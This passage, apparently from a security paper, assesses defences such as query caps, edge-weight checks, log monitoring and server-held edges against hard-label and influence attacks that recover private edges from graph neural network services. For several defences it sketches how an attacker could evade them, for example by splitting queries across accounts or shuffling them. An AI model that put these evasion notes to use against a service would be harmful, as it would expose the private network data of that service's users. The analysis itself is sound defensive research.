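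**Query caps.** A cap of 5,000 queries would stop both hard-label attacks at their published settings. The gradient estimation attack could stay under the cap by using fewer directions per step. It needs 2,400 queries with 12 directions, the fewest Zhang and colleagues tried. They found that using fewer directions made the attack less accurate, which is the closest they came to testing a cap. An attacker could also spread queries over several accounts.

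Counting node predictions instead of requests would be stricter, since each GE query on Cora returns 2,708 predictions. A limit of 10,000 a day would allow three queries, and the full attack would take 18 years (calculated). The limit would also shut out legitimate customers with large graphs.

**Rejecting fractional edge weights** would block GE as published, but not RL-GraphMI. It would not affect callers whose edges are either present or absent. An attacker might get around this defence by rewriting GE to use whole edges, as Mu and colleagues do when attacking graph classifiers.

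A defender could search the query log for suspicious sequences. RL-GraphMI submits the same nodes repeatedly, starting from an empty graph and adding one edge each time. GE's queries come in pairs that differ from a common graph by equal and opposite amounts. Both patterns should be easy to spot, but an attacker could shuffle GE's queries or mix in unrelated ones, and a customer whose network really is growing could send queries that look like RL-GraphMI's.

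A server can refuse graphs from callers and supply all the edges itself. Neither hard-label attack can then run, because both depend on submitting invented graphs. However, the operator can no longer classify customers' own networks.

This also makes every answer depend on the private edges, and influence attacks exploit that dependence. LinkTeller needs about 2,700 queries on Cora, so a cap of 5,000 would not stop it. The operator would also have to stop callers from changing features or adding nodes, and return only labels. A caller could then do little more than look up one fixed label per node. This is probably the safest interface discussed here, but it suits only services whose customers ask about nodes already in the operator's database.
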